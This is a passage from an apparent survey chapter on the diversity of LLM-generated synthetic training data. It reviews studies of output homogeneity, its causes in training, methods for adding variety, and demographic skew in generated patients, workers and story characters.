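Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute the two groups in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* The plot reduces each vector to two dimensions, and when they repeated the analysis with newer models, those dimensions captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Clustering methods that used many more dimensions found more than two groups. They also had a model label what each of 750 new answers compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%, along with 33 rarer comparisons. These percentages total more than 100% because some answers used several metaphors.

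In Jiang and colleagues' own data, 90.2% of the answers mentioned a river and only 3.3% mentioned weaving. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but it did not overstate how similar the models' metaphors for time were, since one dominant idea is less diverse than two equally common ones. But time was one of the least diverse of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried, so the answers about time are more alike than the models' answers usually are.

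The more serious objection is that Jiang and colleagues' only baseline was pairs of answers to different requests, which had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2. Almost any two texts on the same subject would be more alike than that. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of about 0.7, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

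Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but not all of it. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8 even with a sampling method meant to increase variety, two to three times the share among the pairs with different ideas. The ratio is rough because the two figures come from different sets of models and requests. Jiang and colleagues now describe the groups as "visually prominent regions" of the plot and say that the pairs from different requests are not a matched baseline.

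Neither team had human answers for comparison. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so human writers might use the metaphor just as often. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, had human answers because they took their requests from a dataset that volunteers had written. They used 390 requests in 13 languages, each with about three human answers, and had 23 open models answer each one 50 times:

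| Source of two answers to the same request | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| The same model | 0.857 |
| Two different models | 0.750 |
| Two different people | 0.657 |

The last two rows are the fairer comparison, because one person can't answer the same question afresh 50 times. Answers from different models were more alike than answers from different people in 12 of the 13 languages. In Basque, people's answers were more alike.

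Davey and colleagues found the same gap between one model and a group of people when they used two other embedding models, and when they compared only the four-character sequences in the answers. The gap also remained when they cut every answer to 500 characters, which was an important check because the models wrote about four times as much as the people did. They did not repeat these checks for the comparison between different models.

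The smallest models also looked more diverse than they were, because they lapsed into incoherent text in languages such as Japanese and Basque, which made their answers less similar. Without a fidelity score, this incoherence would have been mistaken for greater diversity.

Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, measured similarity without embeddings by asking 105 models for a single word and counting exact matches. The models answered "oak" 95% of the time when asked to name a tree, and "serendipity" 46% of the time when asked for any word. Across 20 categories, the most common answer made up an average of 69% of the models' answers, compared with 36% of first answers in an older survey of American undergraduates. The students had listed as many examples as they could, so the procedures differed, but the gap is large and appeared in 18 of the 20 categories.

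Using several generators should therefore add some variety, though less than using several people would. Even when models don't give the most common answer, they tend to give the same alternative. For example, 91% of the condiment answers other than ketchup were mustard.

### Where the sameness comes from

Developers usually turn a pretrained model into an assistant in several steps, called post-training. They fine-tune it on example answers, then often use preference tuning, which trains it to favour answers like those that people or other models rated more highly. Some add reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

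Karouzos and colleagues measured how much diversity of meaning Olmo 3 lost at each step. The figures are percentages of the pretrained model's diversity, averaged over 15 tasks:

| Version | Fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

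For Think and Instruct, the Vendi score of 16 answers fell from about 3.4 to about 1.8. Think learned from 2.3 million worked answers by two teachers, and Instruct from a broader mixture of sources. Karouzos and colleagues attribute Think's large early loss of diversity to having only two teachers. Comparing the models doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers, because Instruct began as a copy of the fine-tuned Think model and its data differed in other ways too. But if they are right, a student trained on text from one or two teachers will itself produce a narrow range of text.

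Some of the lost diversity consisted of wrong answers, which were not worth keeping. When Karouzos and colleagues looked only at correct answers, 83% of the loss remained on a test of following instructions, but only 38% on a programming test. The tuned models' stories were more alike than the pretrained model's, but an automated judge preferred them in over 97% of comparisons.

Researchers disagree about which training step reduces diversity most. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning preserved diversity and preference tuning reduced it. Parikh found that fine-tuning caused the largest shift towards the answers that most models give in three open model families. In OLMo 3.1 32B, fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the most common answer overall from 23% to 54%, and preference tuning then raised it only to 58%. Some of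 the increase from fine-tuning comes from the model learning to reply with one word at all. Karouzos and colleagues' table suggests that the results may also differ because the developers used different training data.

Pretraining seems to contribute too. Parikh found that, before any fine-tuning, models ranked the overall favourite first among the leading answers in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. Word frequency doesn't explain this, since the favourite was the most frequent word among the models' answers in only 14 of 96 categories.

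Researchers can sometimes trace a model's habit to particular documents. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data of this kind could also explain why different companies' models resemble one another, but they could not test this because the companies don't disclose their training data.

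Another proposed cause is that human raters prefer familiar text, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls typicality bias. Preference tuning can turn a mild bias into a strong one. A common form of it maximises a reward $r(y)$ for each answer $y$, with a penalty of strength $\beta$ for moving away from the starting probabilities $p_0(y)$. The best solution is proportional to $p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. If the answers are equally good, but the raters' taste adds $\alpha\log p_0(y)$ to the reward, then

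$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}$$

Suppose three equally good jokes start with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and $\alpha$ is twice $\beta$. The exponent is then 3, which raises the most familiar joke's probability to about 0.78 and lowers the others to about 0.17 and 0.05.

The formula shows that raters' taste could cause the narrowing, but not how much of it that taste causes. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes models write more predictably, yet hardly increases how much they favor predictable text when judging other writing. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply absorb the raters' taste, though a model could learn to write in a familiar style without learning to favor that style when judging.

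The models that stand in for raters may also be at fault. Developers often train a preference model to predict human ratings, then use it to score answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that several surface features of answers had an average correlation of +0.36 with preference models' choices and −0.12 with people's. A preference model can therefore reward mannerisms that people slightly dislike. Those features are not the same as familiarity, so the result shows only that such distortions happen.

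Models may lose some diversity even without raters or post-training. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) trained thousands of small GPT models on samples from an artificial language whose true probabilities were known. Most of the models were less diverse than the language, but those trained on the smallest samples were more diverse. It is unclear how much this applies to large models trained on human text.

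### Template collapse

Generated texts can also be alike in form. Niklaus and colleagues use the term template collapse for a generator that gives nearly all its outputs the same opening and structure. They had six small generators rewrite web pages as mathematics problems and examined 10,000 outputs from each. They counted two openings as the same if the first ten characters matched. The student scores in the last column are averages over their four formats:

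| Generator | Different openings | Outputs with the commonest opening | Equations correct | Outputs with no digits | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 1,897 | 3,235 | 57.3% | 23.0% | 16.55 |
| Falcon 3 | 476 | 3,733 | 71.1% | 2.1% | 15.54 |
| Granite 3.1 | 1,627 | 1,152 | 61.8% | 1.9% | 14.87 |
| Llama 3.2 | 1,041 | 2,481 | 71.6% | 0.7% | 14.79 |
| Gemma 3 | 1,857 | 3,559 | 68.1% | 7.7% | 14.72 |
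| Qwen 3 | 40 | 7,619 | 78.9% | 0.1% | 14.49 |

Qwen 3 began 7,619 of its 10,000 outputs with the same label, "Problem:". It followed the instructions best and made the fewest arithmetic errors, but the student models trained on its outputs did worst. SmolLM2 followed the instructions worst, but its students did best. In a sample of 1,000 outputs from each, only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions, while all of Qwen 3's had both a problem and a solution. SmolLM2's outputs also varied more in length, from 4 to 4,000 tokens, compared with 100 to 2,600 for Qwen 3's.

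Niklaus and colleagues conclude that diversity matters more than keeping to the format, but their figures support this only weakly. Across their data, the rank correlation between consistent formatting and student performance was −0.29. This is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01), but differences in consistency account for only about 8% of the variation in performance ranks (0.29 squared). The table also has a clear exception, in which Gemma 3 used almost four times as many openings as Falcon 3, yet its students scored lower.

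SmolLM2's developers had fine-tuned it on rewriting tasks, and Niklaus and colleagues think this probably explains its advantage over the other generators. Just over half of its students' lead over Qwen 3's students came from SQuAD v2, which tests answering questions about a passage. Better rewriting could explain that lead without any benefit from varied openings.

It is also hard to judge the rest of a text from its first ten characters. One output that begins with "Problem:" can be about a spinning disc and another about a bakery, and a developer could easily delete the label from both. To test whether the repeated opening itself does harm, a developer could train one student on Qwen 3's outputs unchanged and another on the same outputs without the label.

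## Ways of getting more varied text

A developer who wants more varied text can change how the generator picks its words, what the prompt asks for, or which model does the writing. Five methods are common:

| Method | What varies | What stays the same | Risk to accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher sampling temperature | The choice of each token | The prompt and the model's ranking of tokens | Wrong tokens become more likely |
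| Attributes drawn at random | The listed features, such as length or place | Everything that is not on the list | The text may no longer fit its label |
| Seed documents or personas | The subject matter, or the person involved | The generator's habits of style and structure | Errors in the document, or invented details about the person |
| Several answers per request, with probabilities | The ideas within each batch | The model and its knowledge | Smaller models write worse |
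| Several generators | The habits of individual models | The habits that models share | Each model adds its own errors |

### Raising the temperature

A higher temperature flattens the generator's probabilities but doesn't change their order. Suppose a model asked to name a tree gives "oak" a probability of 0.95, "maple" 0.04 and "baobab" 0.01. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.76, 0.16 and 0.08, so about three-quarters of the answers are still "oak". The flattening also makes errors more likely where only one token is right. If the correct digit in a sum has a probability of 0.99 and a wrong digit has 0.01, the same temperature raises the wrong digit's probability to 0.09.

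Temperature can reverse some of the narrowing that comes from preference tuning, but it weakens the useful effects of tuning too. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, blame much of the narrowing on raters' taste for familiar text. Among 6,874 pairs of answers with the same correctness rating, raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful. This taste raises the starting probabilities $p_0(y)$ to a power $\gamma$ greater than 1. If the answers also differ in real quality $r(y)$, tuning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ gives

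$$p(y)\propto p_0(y)^{\gamma}\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Sampling whole answers at a temperature of $\gamma$ changes this to

$$p(y)^{1/\gamma}\propto p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/(\gamma\beta)}$$

The familiar answers lose their extra advantage, but quality also has less influence. If $\gamma$ is 3 and tuning had made a nonsensical joke 1,000 times less likely because of its poor quality, that factor shrinks to its cube root, 10. In practice, programs apply the temperature token by token, so the reversal is only approximate.

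Chung, Kamar and Amershi (2023), in *Increasing Diversity While Maintaining Accuracy*, measured this trade-off by having GPT-3 write training examples for eight classification tasks. They tried raising the temperature from 0.3 to as high as 1.3, and they tried logit suppression, which lowers the probability of the 100 tokens generated most often so far. Both methods made the texts more varied and the labels less accurate, and suppression reduced accuracy more. Student models still did better with either method than with a temperature of 0.3 alone, but combining the two was hardly better than using a high temperature alone.

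Wrong labels greatly reduced the benefit of using both methods, which raised students' accuracy by 9.4 points with the original labels and by 17.8 points after a stronger classifier corrected every label. For most tasks, that classifier had been trained on real labelled examples, which a developer who needs generated text may not have. But students also became more accurate than GPT-3 when the labels of just 180 texts were corrected and small classifiers were trained to extend the corrections to the rest.

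Changing the sampling settings seems to add less variety with recent models. Tripto, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model Is Not a Crowd*, had language models write comments on YouTube videos. When they changed only the sampling settings of a single model, variety of meaning (one minus the average similarity) rose from 0.56 to 0.57, and the wording became more repetitive on several measures. This is probably because, as *PRISM* (2026) suggests, post-training can narrow the range of text a model is likely to write, and changing the sampling settings doesn't undo that.

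### Drawing attributes at random

The random words in the TinyStories prompts are an early example of varying the prompt. Yu, Zhuang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Model as Attributed Training Data Generator*, did the same with broader features, in a method called AttrPrompt. For news articles, it works like this:

1. ChatGPT suggests features that distinguish one article from another, and a person picks the best: subtopic, location, style and length.
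2. ChatGPT suggests values for the subtopics and styles. The locations are six continents.
3. ChatGPT checks each subtopic against similar topics, and the developer drops any that fit more than one. Trade tariffs, for example, could belong to either "economy" or "international business".
4. For each article, a program draws one value of each feature at random and puts it into the prompt.

Here are the two kinds of prompt, slightly reworded and filled in for one topic:

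| Plain prompt | Attributed prompt |
|---|---|
| You write for a newspaper. Write a New York Times article about the federal budget. | You write for a newspaper. Write a New York Times article about the federal budget. Focus on defence spending, use 30 to 80 words, write in the style of investigative journalism and set the article in North America. |

Ten subtopics, six locations, five styles and two lengths give 600 different prompts per topic. Yu and colleagues generated as many texts as there were in each real training set and trained a small classifier, BERT, to recognise the topic or product category. The scores are percentages of correct answers on real text:

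| Training text | New York Times | Amazon reviews | Reddit | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 75.5 | 57.3 | 53.5 | 42.9 |
| Attributed prompts, without step 3 | 80.4 | 61.7 | 61.2 | 45.9 |
| Attributed prompts | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 49.0 |
| Real text | 83.8 | 82.2 | 84.2 | 67.6 |

Adding attributes to the prompts closed 70% of the gap between plain prompts and real text on the New York Times topics, 35% on Amazon reviews, and less on the other two datasets. About half of the gain on Amazon and Stack Exchange came from step 3, which makes the labels clearer and, if anything, reduces variety.

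The comparison also favours generated text because the generated sets had equal numbers of articles per topic and the test sets were close to equal, whereas the largest topic in the real New York Times training set had 357 times as many articles as the smallest. But attributed text also helped when added to the real training set, raising accuracy on all four datasets by 1.7 to 9.3 points. Adding plain text slightly lowered accuracy on Amazon.

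Attributed prompts are longer, so generating 1,000 New York Times articles cost $1.05 instead of $0.76. Yet students trained on attributed text did at least as well with 5% of the spending, which at those prices means about 330 attributed articles instead of 9,000 plain ones. In a separate test, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 helped much less than adding attributes. It changed the plain-prompt score from 76.0% to 76.6% and lowered the attributed-prompt score from 81.3% to 79.5%.

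The plain articles also had a strong regional bias. A classifier placed 68% of them in North America and 0.69% in Africa. These figures are rough, because the classifier agreed with human annotations on only 82% of a sample of plain articles, many of which had no clear location. The real articles leaned towards North America too, so the generator was partly reproducing the newspaper's own bias. But it set tennis stories in Oceania more often than in North America, while the real tennis stories were set more often in North America.

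With attributed prompts, the locations were roughly balanced, and 96 of 100 sampled articles had the location the prompt requested. Equal shares for six continents match neither the newspaper's coverage nor the world's population, but a developer can change the shares.

The sample articles about the federal budget show that the list of attributes leaves out much of the variation in real articles. All three plain articles open in Washington and announce a new budget. The attributed ones vary the country, covering budgets in Germany, Mexico and Japan. The real ones vary in ways that aren't on the list, with subjects such as Detroit's creditors and the Postal Service's health plan.

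Asking for unusual combinations may also lead the generator to invent details. The Japanese article reports a 20% budget cut at a regional development foundation, and nobody checked whether the foundation exists. Invented details hardly matter when training a topic classifier, but they would in text meant to teach a model facts.

### Seeding with documents or personas

A seed document adds variety that no one has to list in advance. When Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages, for example, the range of subjects came from the web collection. The generated text can still be uniform in form, as when Qwen 3 began most of its mathematics problems with the same word.

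Including real examples in the prompt can also improve accuracy. When Chung and colleagues started with 15 to 18 real examples per task, both the labels and the student models became more accurate. The texts also became slightly more varied, unless the researchers used logit suppression as well.

A persona is a short description of an invented person, and the generator writes as that person or about them. Persona Hub is a large collection of these descriptions. Personas are easy to combine with any task, but a new persona does not guarantee a very different text. If the generator is asked to write a percentage problem as a nurse and then as a farmer, it might produce the same calculation twice, once about medicine and once about seed.

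In *Privasis*, Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million records, such as medical notes and legal letters, containing private information about invented people. For each record, a program drew a first name from a US list, and a language model filled in a profile, including an event in the person's life. The model then listed possible record types, situations and formats, and the program picked from each list at random. The model wrote a draft and revised it up to three times. The program decided whether to accept each revision using two scores, one for realism and detail and one for how much the revision changed the effective number of different texts in a sample of finished records (the Vendi score).

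To find out which parts of the method mattered, they removed some of them and generated 500 records with each version:

| Version | Vendi score | Average similarity | Variety of word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 57.3 | 0.322 | 0.890 |
| No record types or formats | 39.4 | 0.408 | 0.905 |
| No revision | 53.2 | 0.324 | 0.885 |
| Revision without the Vendi score | 50.1 | 0.354 | 0.863 |

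Without record types and formats, the 500 records counted as only 39 different texts, although each still had its own invented person. The variety of word pairs rose slightly, so a developer who checked only the wording would have missed the loss. Kim and colleagues did not remove the profiles, so the experiment does not measure how much the invented people contributed. It suggests that changing the person is not enough if the kind of document stays the same. The profiles were also demographically skewed, with few East Asian or Latin American people.

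Revising drafts for realism made the records more alike. Selecting texts by their effect on the Vendi score more than reversed this, but such selection is almost bound to raise that score. Measured by average similarity, the texts from the full method were no more varied than those produced without revision. The ablation also measured only the texts, so it is unclear how much a student model would gain from the extra variety.

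### Asking for several answers with their probabilities

A model that gives the same joke every time may still be able to produce others. Verbalized sampling prompts the model for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, with a probability for each. The model writes these probabilities as ordinary text, so they may not match the ones it uses to pick tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that a model asked for one joke will most likely give the most familiar one, while a model asked for a distribution will most likely give a range of jokes. A developer can also ask only for answers with a probability below some threshold, and lower thresholds give more varied answers.

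Much of the benefit comes from asking for a list. On a scale where 100 means the answers have nothing in common, jokes scored 30.0 when the models wrote them one at a time, 58.8 in plain lists and 62.5 in lists with probabilities. Stories scored 22.2, 29.6 and 34.7, in the same order. But human judges rated the variety of stories almost the same for single requests (2.74 out of 4) and plain lists (2.76), and higher for lists with probabilities (3.06).

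*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little benefit from asking for probabilities. On a set of simple questions with many answers, GPT-4o reached a coverage of 92.8% when asked for all the answers, up to 100, and 87.2% when the prompt also asked for probabilities. A small Llama model did slightly better with probabilities, at 93.8% against 92.4%. The two papers may disagree because listing known answers is a different task from writing stories.

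For training data, the most relevant test in *Verbalized Sampling* used 1,000 competition-style mathematics questions that GPT-4.1 wrote in different ways. Another model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the solutions. Three students then learned from each set, and these are their average scores on three mathematics tests:

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the questions | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
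| No fine-tuning | 27.2 | 30.5 | 40.7 |
| One at a time | 26.1 | 31.4 | 34.5 |
| Five at a time | 30.5 | 31.0 | 42.1 |
| Five at a time, with probabilities | 32.7 | 33.6 | 45.5 |

Training on questions written one at a time made two of the three student models worse than before. Adding probabilities to lists of questions raised scores by 2.2 to 3.4 points over lists alone, but by only 0.3 to 1.6 points when the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the questions. Smaller generators also gained less variety in creative writing and lost more quality when producing several answers at once. Long lists lower quality too, so the experiments asked for only five answers at a time.

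### Using several generators

With several generators, two texts are less likely to share one model's habits. Suppose $K$ models each write an equal share of the answers. Two answers chosen at random come from the same model with probability $1/K$, so their average similarity is

$$\bar{s}_K=\frac{1}{K}\,s_{\text{same}}+\left(1-\frac{1}{K}\right)s_{\text{different}}$$

Davey and colleagues' averages give 0.857 for one model, 0.80 for two, 0.77 for five and 0.76 for fifteen. Adding a second model provides half of the possible improvement. No number of models brings the figure below 0.750, which is still well above the 0.657 for different people.

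Tripto and colleagues saw this pattern of diminishing returns when they had up to about 15 models comment on each video. They also found that models from the same company were more alike, so a developer should choose generators from different companies.

They compared adding models with adding "aspects", which are topics or attitudes that the prompt tells a model to adopt. In the main experiment, they took the aspects from real comments on the same video, an advantage that a developer without human text would not have. In a second experiment, a language model suggested aspects for newer videos. For news videos, the variety of meaning was:

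| Source of the comments | Variety of meaning |
|---|---|
| Several models, no aspects | 0.58 |
| One model, with aspects | 0.61 |
| Several models, with aspects | 0.62 |
| People | 0.65 |

One model with good instructions wrote more varied comments than several models without them. But using several models gave more variety in tone, which includes sentiment, emotion and humour. In the main experiment, several models scored 0.87 on this measure, compared with 0.83 for one model and 0.86 for people.

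Two annotators rated the more varied comments as more natural. The average score out of 5 was 2.74 for comments from one model, 3.12 for those from several models and 3.60 for those from several models with aspects. Human comments scored 4.28.

Changing the generator can also have a large effect on how varied the text is. Kim and colleagues ran their method with nine models, and the Vendi score ranged from 51 for GPT-5 to 80 for Llama 4 Maverick. The scores may partly reflect length, since GPT-5's records averaged 1,168 words and Llama 4 Maverick's averaged 356.

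### When does variety help the student?

A topic classifier has to learn which differences between texts don't change the topic, so it needs varied examples within each topic. Attributed prompts reduced the average similarity of generated New York Times articles on the same topic from 0.568 to 0.474. Across the whole dataset, however, average similarity rose from 0.135 to 0.182, because articles on different topics became more alike. The vocabulary grew only from 20,600 words to 21,400, compared with 70,800 in the real articles. Accuracy still rose by almost six points, which neither whole-dataset measure would have predicted.

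Yu and colleagues also checked whether a few especially good attribute values could explain the gain. Fixing one feature at a time, for example by giving every article the same style, usually lowered accuracy. When they combined the values that had worked best individually into a single prompt, the student did clearly worse than one trained on random combinations, so the variety itself was helping.

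More variety made almost no difference in Tripto and colleagues' main test of training value. They trained BERT to recognise seven categories of emotion in comments and tested it on human ones. The score is macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and gives each emotion equal weight:

| Training comments | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Human | 0.64 |
| One model | 0.63 |
| Several models | 0.62 |
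| One model, with aspects | 0.64 |
| Several models, with aspects | 0.64 |

The study's design probably hid some of the effect of variety. For each human comment, Tripto and colleagues picked a generated comment about the same video with the same emotion, and of similar length where possible. All the training sets therefore covered the same videos and had a similar balance of emotions. They differed mostly in how varied their ideas and wording were, and the student model may not have needed more of that variety to recognise an emotion.

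They also tested the effect of limited human data by keeping only 10%, 25% or 50% of the human comments and filling the rest of the training set with generated ones. They report that students did nearly as well as with the full human set. This result supports generated text less strongly than it seems to, because even 10% of the full set of 37,941 comments is almost 3,800, and students trained only on generated comments had already come close to the human score.

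Generated comments were more useful for adding examples of rare emotions. Fear made up only 2.3% of the human comments, and a student trained on them found 34% of the fearful comments in the test. Tripto and colleagues replaced some comments expressing common emotions with generated comments expressing rare ones, keeping the total the same. A student trained on this mix found 65% of the fearful comments, although the share of its "fear" labels that were correct fell from 73% to 57%. Macro F1 rose to 0.66, the best result in the experiment.

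## Which people appear in generated text

When a prompt doesn't specify who a text is about, the generator determines who appears. The resulting mix of people can differ greatly from any real population. ChatGPT, for example, set most of its plain news articles in North America. Nearly all the evidence comes from audits, in which researchers generate texts to study a model rather than to train another one. Audits show what a generator tends to write for certain prompts, but not who appears in the datasets that developers train on.

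### The representation ratio

The representation ratio divides a group's share of the people in generated text, $p(g)$, by its share in a reference distribution, $p^*(g)$:

$$R(g)=\frac{p(g)}{p^*(g)}$$

A ratio of 1 means that the group is as common in the text as in the reference distribution.

Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025), in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women’s cardiovascular symptoms*, had GPT-4 write 1,000 short cases of heart failure. The patient was a man in 901 of them, although only about half of real patients are men:

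| | Share of generated cases | Share of real patients | Representation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 90.1% | about 50% | 1.80 |
| Women | 9.9% | about 50% | 0.20 |

High ratios are hard to compare between groups, because the ratio can't exceed $1/p^*(g)$. That limit is 2 for a group that makes up half the population and 50 for one that makes up 2%. Some researchers instead subtract one share from the other and report the difference in percentage points. This can make the loss of a small group look minor, since a group with a 2% share can lose at most 2 points, even if it disappears completely.

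The ratio also depends on the reference distribution researchers choose. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026) compared the author names that models invented with the names in an academic dataset. English and Western names had ratios of 1.5 to 1.6, and Russian names had ratios of 0.60 to 0.67. The paper describes the overall ethnic bias as modest.

### Working out who is in a text

Before calculating a ratio, researchers have to decide which group each person in the text belongs to. They usually rely on names, gendered words or labels that the generator supplies.

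Shieh, Vassel and colleagues (2024), in *Laissez-Faire Harms*, estimated race from first names, because about 91% of their generated stories gave no surnames. They mainly used the records of 27 million Florida voters who had stated their race. Of the voters called John, 88.0% were White, so each John in a story counts as 0.88 of a White person, and the remaining 0.12 is divided among other groups. The estimated share of a race is the average over all $n$ characters:

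$$p(\text{race})=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(\text{race}\mid\text{name}_i)$$

This avoids treating every John as White, but it can make a dataset look more diverse than it is. A hundred stories about men called John would count as having 12 non-White characters, even if nothing in the stories suggested it. If a story described a John as Black, the method would still count him as 88% White.

Pronouns, titles and words such as "mother" indicate gender more reliably. When Shieh and colleagues checked their automatic method on 4,600 texts, 98% of the genders it identified were right, and it missed 3%.

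Counting gendered words is less exact than counting people. *Investigating Gender Bias in LLM-Generated Stories via Psychological Stereotypes* (Masoudian, Escobedo and colleagues, 2025) used a list of 14,255 gendered words and names to calculate how much of each story was male or female. By this measure, a story about a girl who constantly mentions her father and brothers could count as mostly male.

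Researchers can avoid guessing each person's gender and ethnicity by having the generator output them, as van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) did in *Generating the Modal Worker*. But a generator that fills in an "ethnicity" field might never include ethnicity in an ordinary story, and asking for the label may change which people it generates.

### Simulated patients

The heart failure cases came from a larger experiment in which Krieger and colleagues ran each of ten versions of a prompt 100 times for 15 cardiovascular conditions, producing 15,000 cases per model. GPT-4 over-represented men in 14 of the 15 conditions, by an average of 30 percentage points. The newer GPT-4o over-represented men in 11 conditions, by an average of 19 points, and women in the other four, by 17 points.

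GPT-4o's average error was smaller, but some of its individual errors were large. Men made up 92.7% of the 1,000 heart attack patients it generated, compared with about 61% of real patients. The ratio of women's generated share to their real share was therefore 0.19, about as low as in GPT-4's heart failure cases.

Models that reason before answering did no better. Docking, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, had o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 write 36,000 cases covering 18 conditions, and specified that the patients were in the United States. For each condition, they subtracted a group's published share of real patients from its share of the generated ones. They report the results with a percent sign, but these are differences in percentage points. If 60% of generated HIV patients were Black and the real share was 40%, the difference would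 be +20 points. The table gives the median over the 18 conditions, with the range in brackets:

| Group | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Black | +44 (−12 to +75) | +31 (−21 to +81) |
| White | −8.2 (−56 to +33) | −21 (−63 to +41) |
| Hispanic | −14 (−27 to +0.7) | −8.8 (−26 to +53) |
| Asian | −4.6 (−37 to 0) | −4.4 (−35 to +47) |
| Women | −27 (−47 to +31) | −23 (−47 to +33) |

In an earlier study that used the same conditions, GPT-4 over-represented Black patients by a median of 15 points. That study's prompts differed slightly, so the comparison is approximate. People also stereotypically associate several of the conditions, such as sarcoidosis and lupus, with Black patients, so the medians don't describe medicine as a whole.

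Docking and colleagues read the reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 wrote before 20 of its cases. The model wrote that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group and then chose a patient from that group, without considering percentages. The sample is small, but it suggests how accurate medical knowledge can produce an inaccurate dataset. If 55% of people with a disease are women, a generator that always picks the more likely gender will write only about women. The ratio of generated share to real share will then be 1.82 for women and 0 for men.

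Veenhuizen and O'Malley (2025), in *Demographic biases in AI-generated simulated patient cohorts*, asked two OpenAI models for 250 British patients each, without specifying a condition, and compared the patients with the 2021 census of England and Wales. The models were GPT-3.5 and one that the paper calls "GPT-4-mini-2024-07-18", though the date suggests it was GPT-4o mini.

Men made up 64.7% of the GPT-3.5 patients and 92.8% of the second model's, so women appeared at about 0.69 and 0.14 times their share of the population. Neither model generated a patient under 25, although that age group makes up 29% of the population. The oldest patient was no more than 47 in one set and 56 in the other. The second model's output contained only nine combinations of first name and surname, and 186 of its 250 patients were named John.

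The results on ethnicity are weaker. A tool that estimates ethnicity from names classified 74.4% of the GPT-3.5 patients as White British, exactly the census figure, and found no Black or Asian patients. But many Black British people have names like John Smith, which such a tool would probably classify as White British. The tool couldn't estimate ethnicity for the second set because the set had too few different names.

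### One typical person for each job

Van der Linden and colleagues found the same tendency toward a typical person in profiles of American workers. They asked four models for profiles in 41 occupations, usually 10,000 per occupation from each model, and compared them with official employment statistics. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender. The share of workers with the same gender was 99% for GPT-4 and 89% for Gemini 2.5.

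The models sometimes favoured the gender that is less common in an occupation. Only 23% of American chefs are women, but each of the four models generated mostly female chefs. Women made up 85% of the software developers that Gemini generated, compared with 20% in reality. The researchers suspect that attempts to make some models' output more diverse went too far.

Averaged over all occupations and models, the share of White workers was 31 percentage points too low and that of Black workers 9 points too low. The share of Hispanic workers was 17 points too high and that of Asian workers 12 points too high. Because Black workers are a much smaller group than White workers, the 9-point shortfall nearly removed them from many occupations.

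Part of the shortfall for White workers is probably due to double counting. American employment statistics count a White Hispanic worker in both groups, whereas the models gave more than one label to fewer than 1% of workers. The four differences add up to −11 points instead of zero, so double counting may account for roughly 11 points of the shortfalls. It also weakens the paper's conclusion that the models almost erased mixed-race people, because the paper treats all the overlap in the statistics as mixed race.

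### Characters in stories

Shieh and colleagues prompted five models from 2023 to write 500,000 stories about Americans at school, at work, or with partners, friends and siblings. Half of the prompts gave no character power over another, and in those stories an estimated 71% to 84% of characters were White, depending on the model and the setting. The median ratio for White characters was 1.25 in school stories and 1.34 in work stories. In the work stories, the ratio was 0.66 for Native Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders and 0.22 for people with Middle Eastern or North African names. The ratio was 1.07 for women and 0.10 for non-binary people.

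These estimates probably understate how uniform the characters were. A dataset containing only Johns and Sarahs, in equal numbers, would count as 81% White by the same method.

Masoudian and colleagues conducted the audit closest to real training data, using a prompt adapted from TinyStories. They collected 148,082 children's stories from five models. When the prompt asked only for a simple story, male words made up 69% to 73% of all gendered words for four of the models. The figure was 47% for the smallest model, whose stories readers rated lowest for quality.

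Adding one randomly chosen feature to the prompt, usually a personality trait, reduced the male share for those four models, from 72% to 64% in GPT-4o's case. Random features like those Eldan and Li used for variety might therefore also improve the gender balance. A second feature made less difference, and the male share was higher with six features than with two.

With GPT-4o, the male share was about 15 percentage points higher for stereotypically masculine traits than for stereotypically feminine ones. Developers who draw traits at random should therefore check that their list doesn't lean towards one gender's stereotypes.

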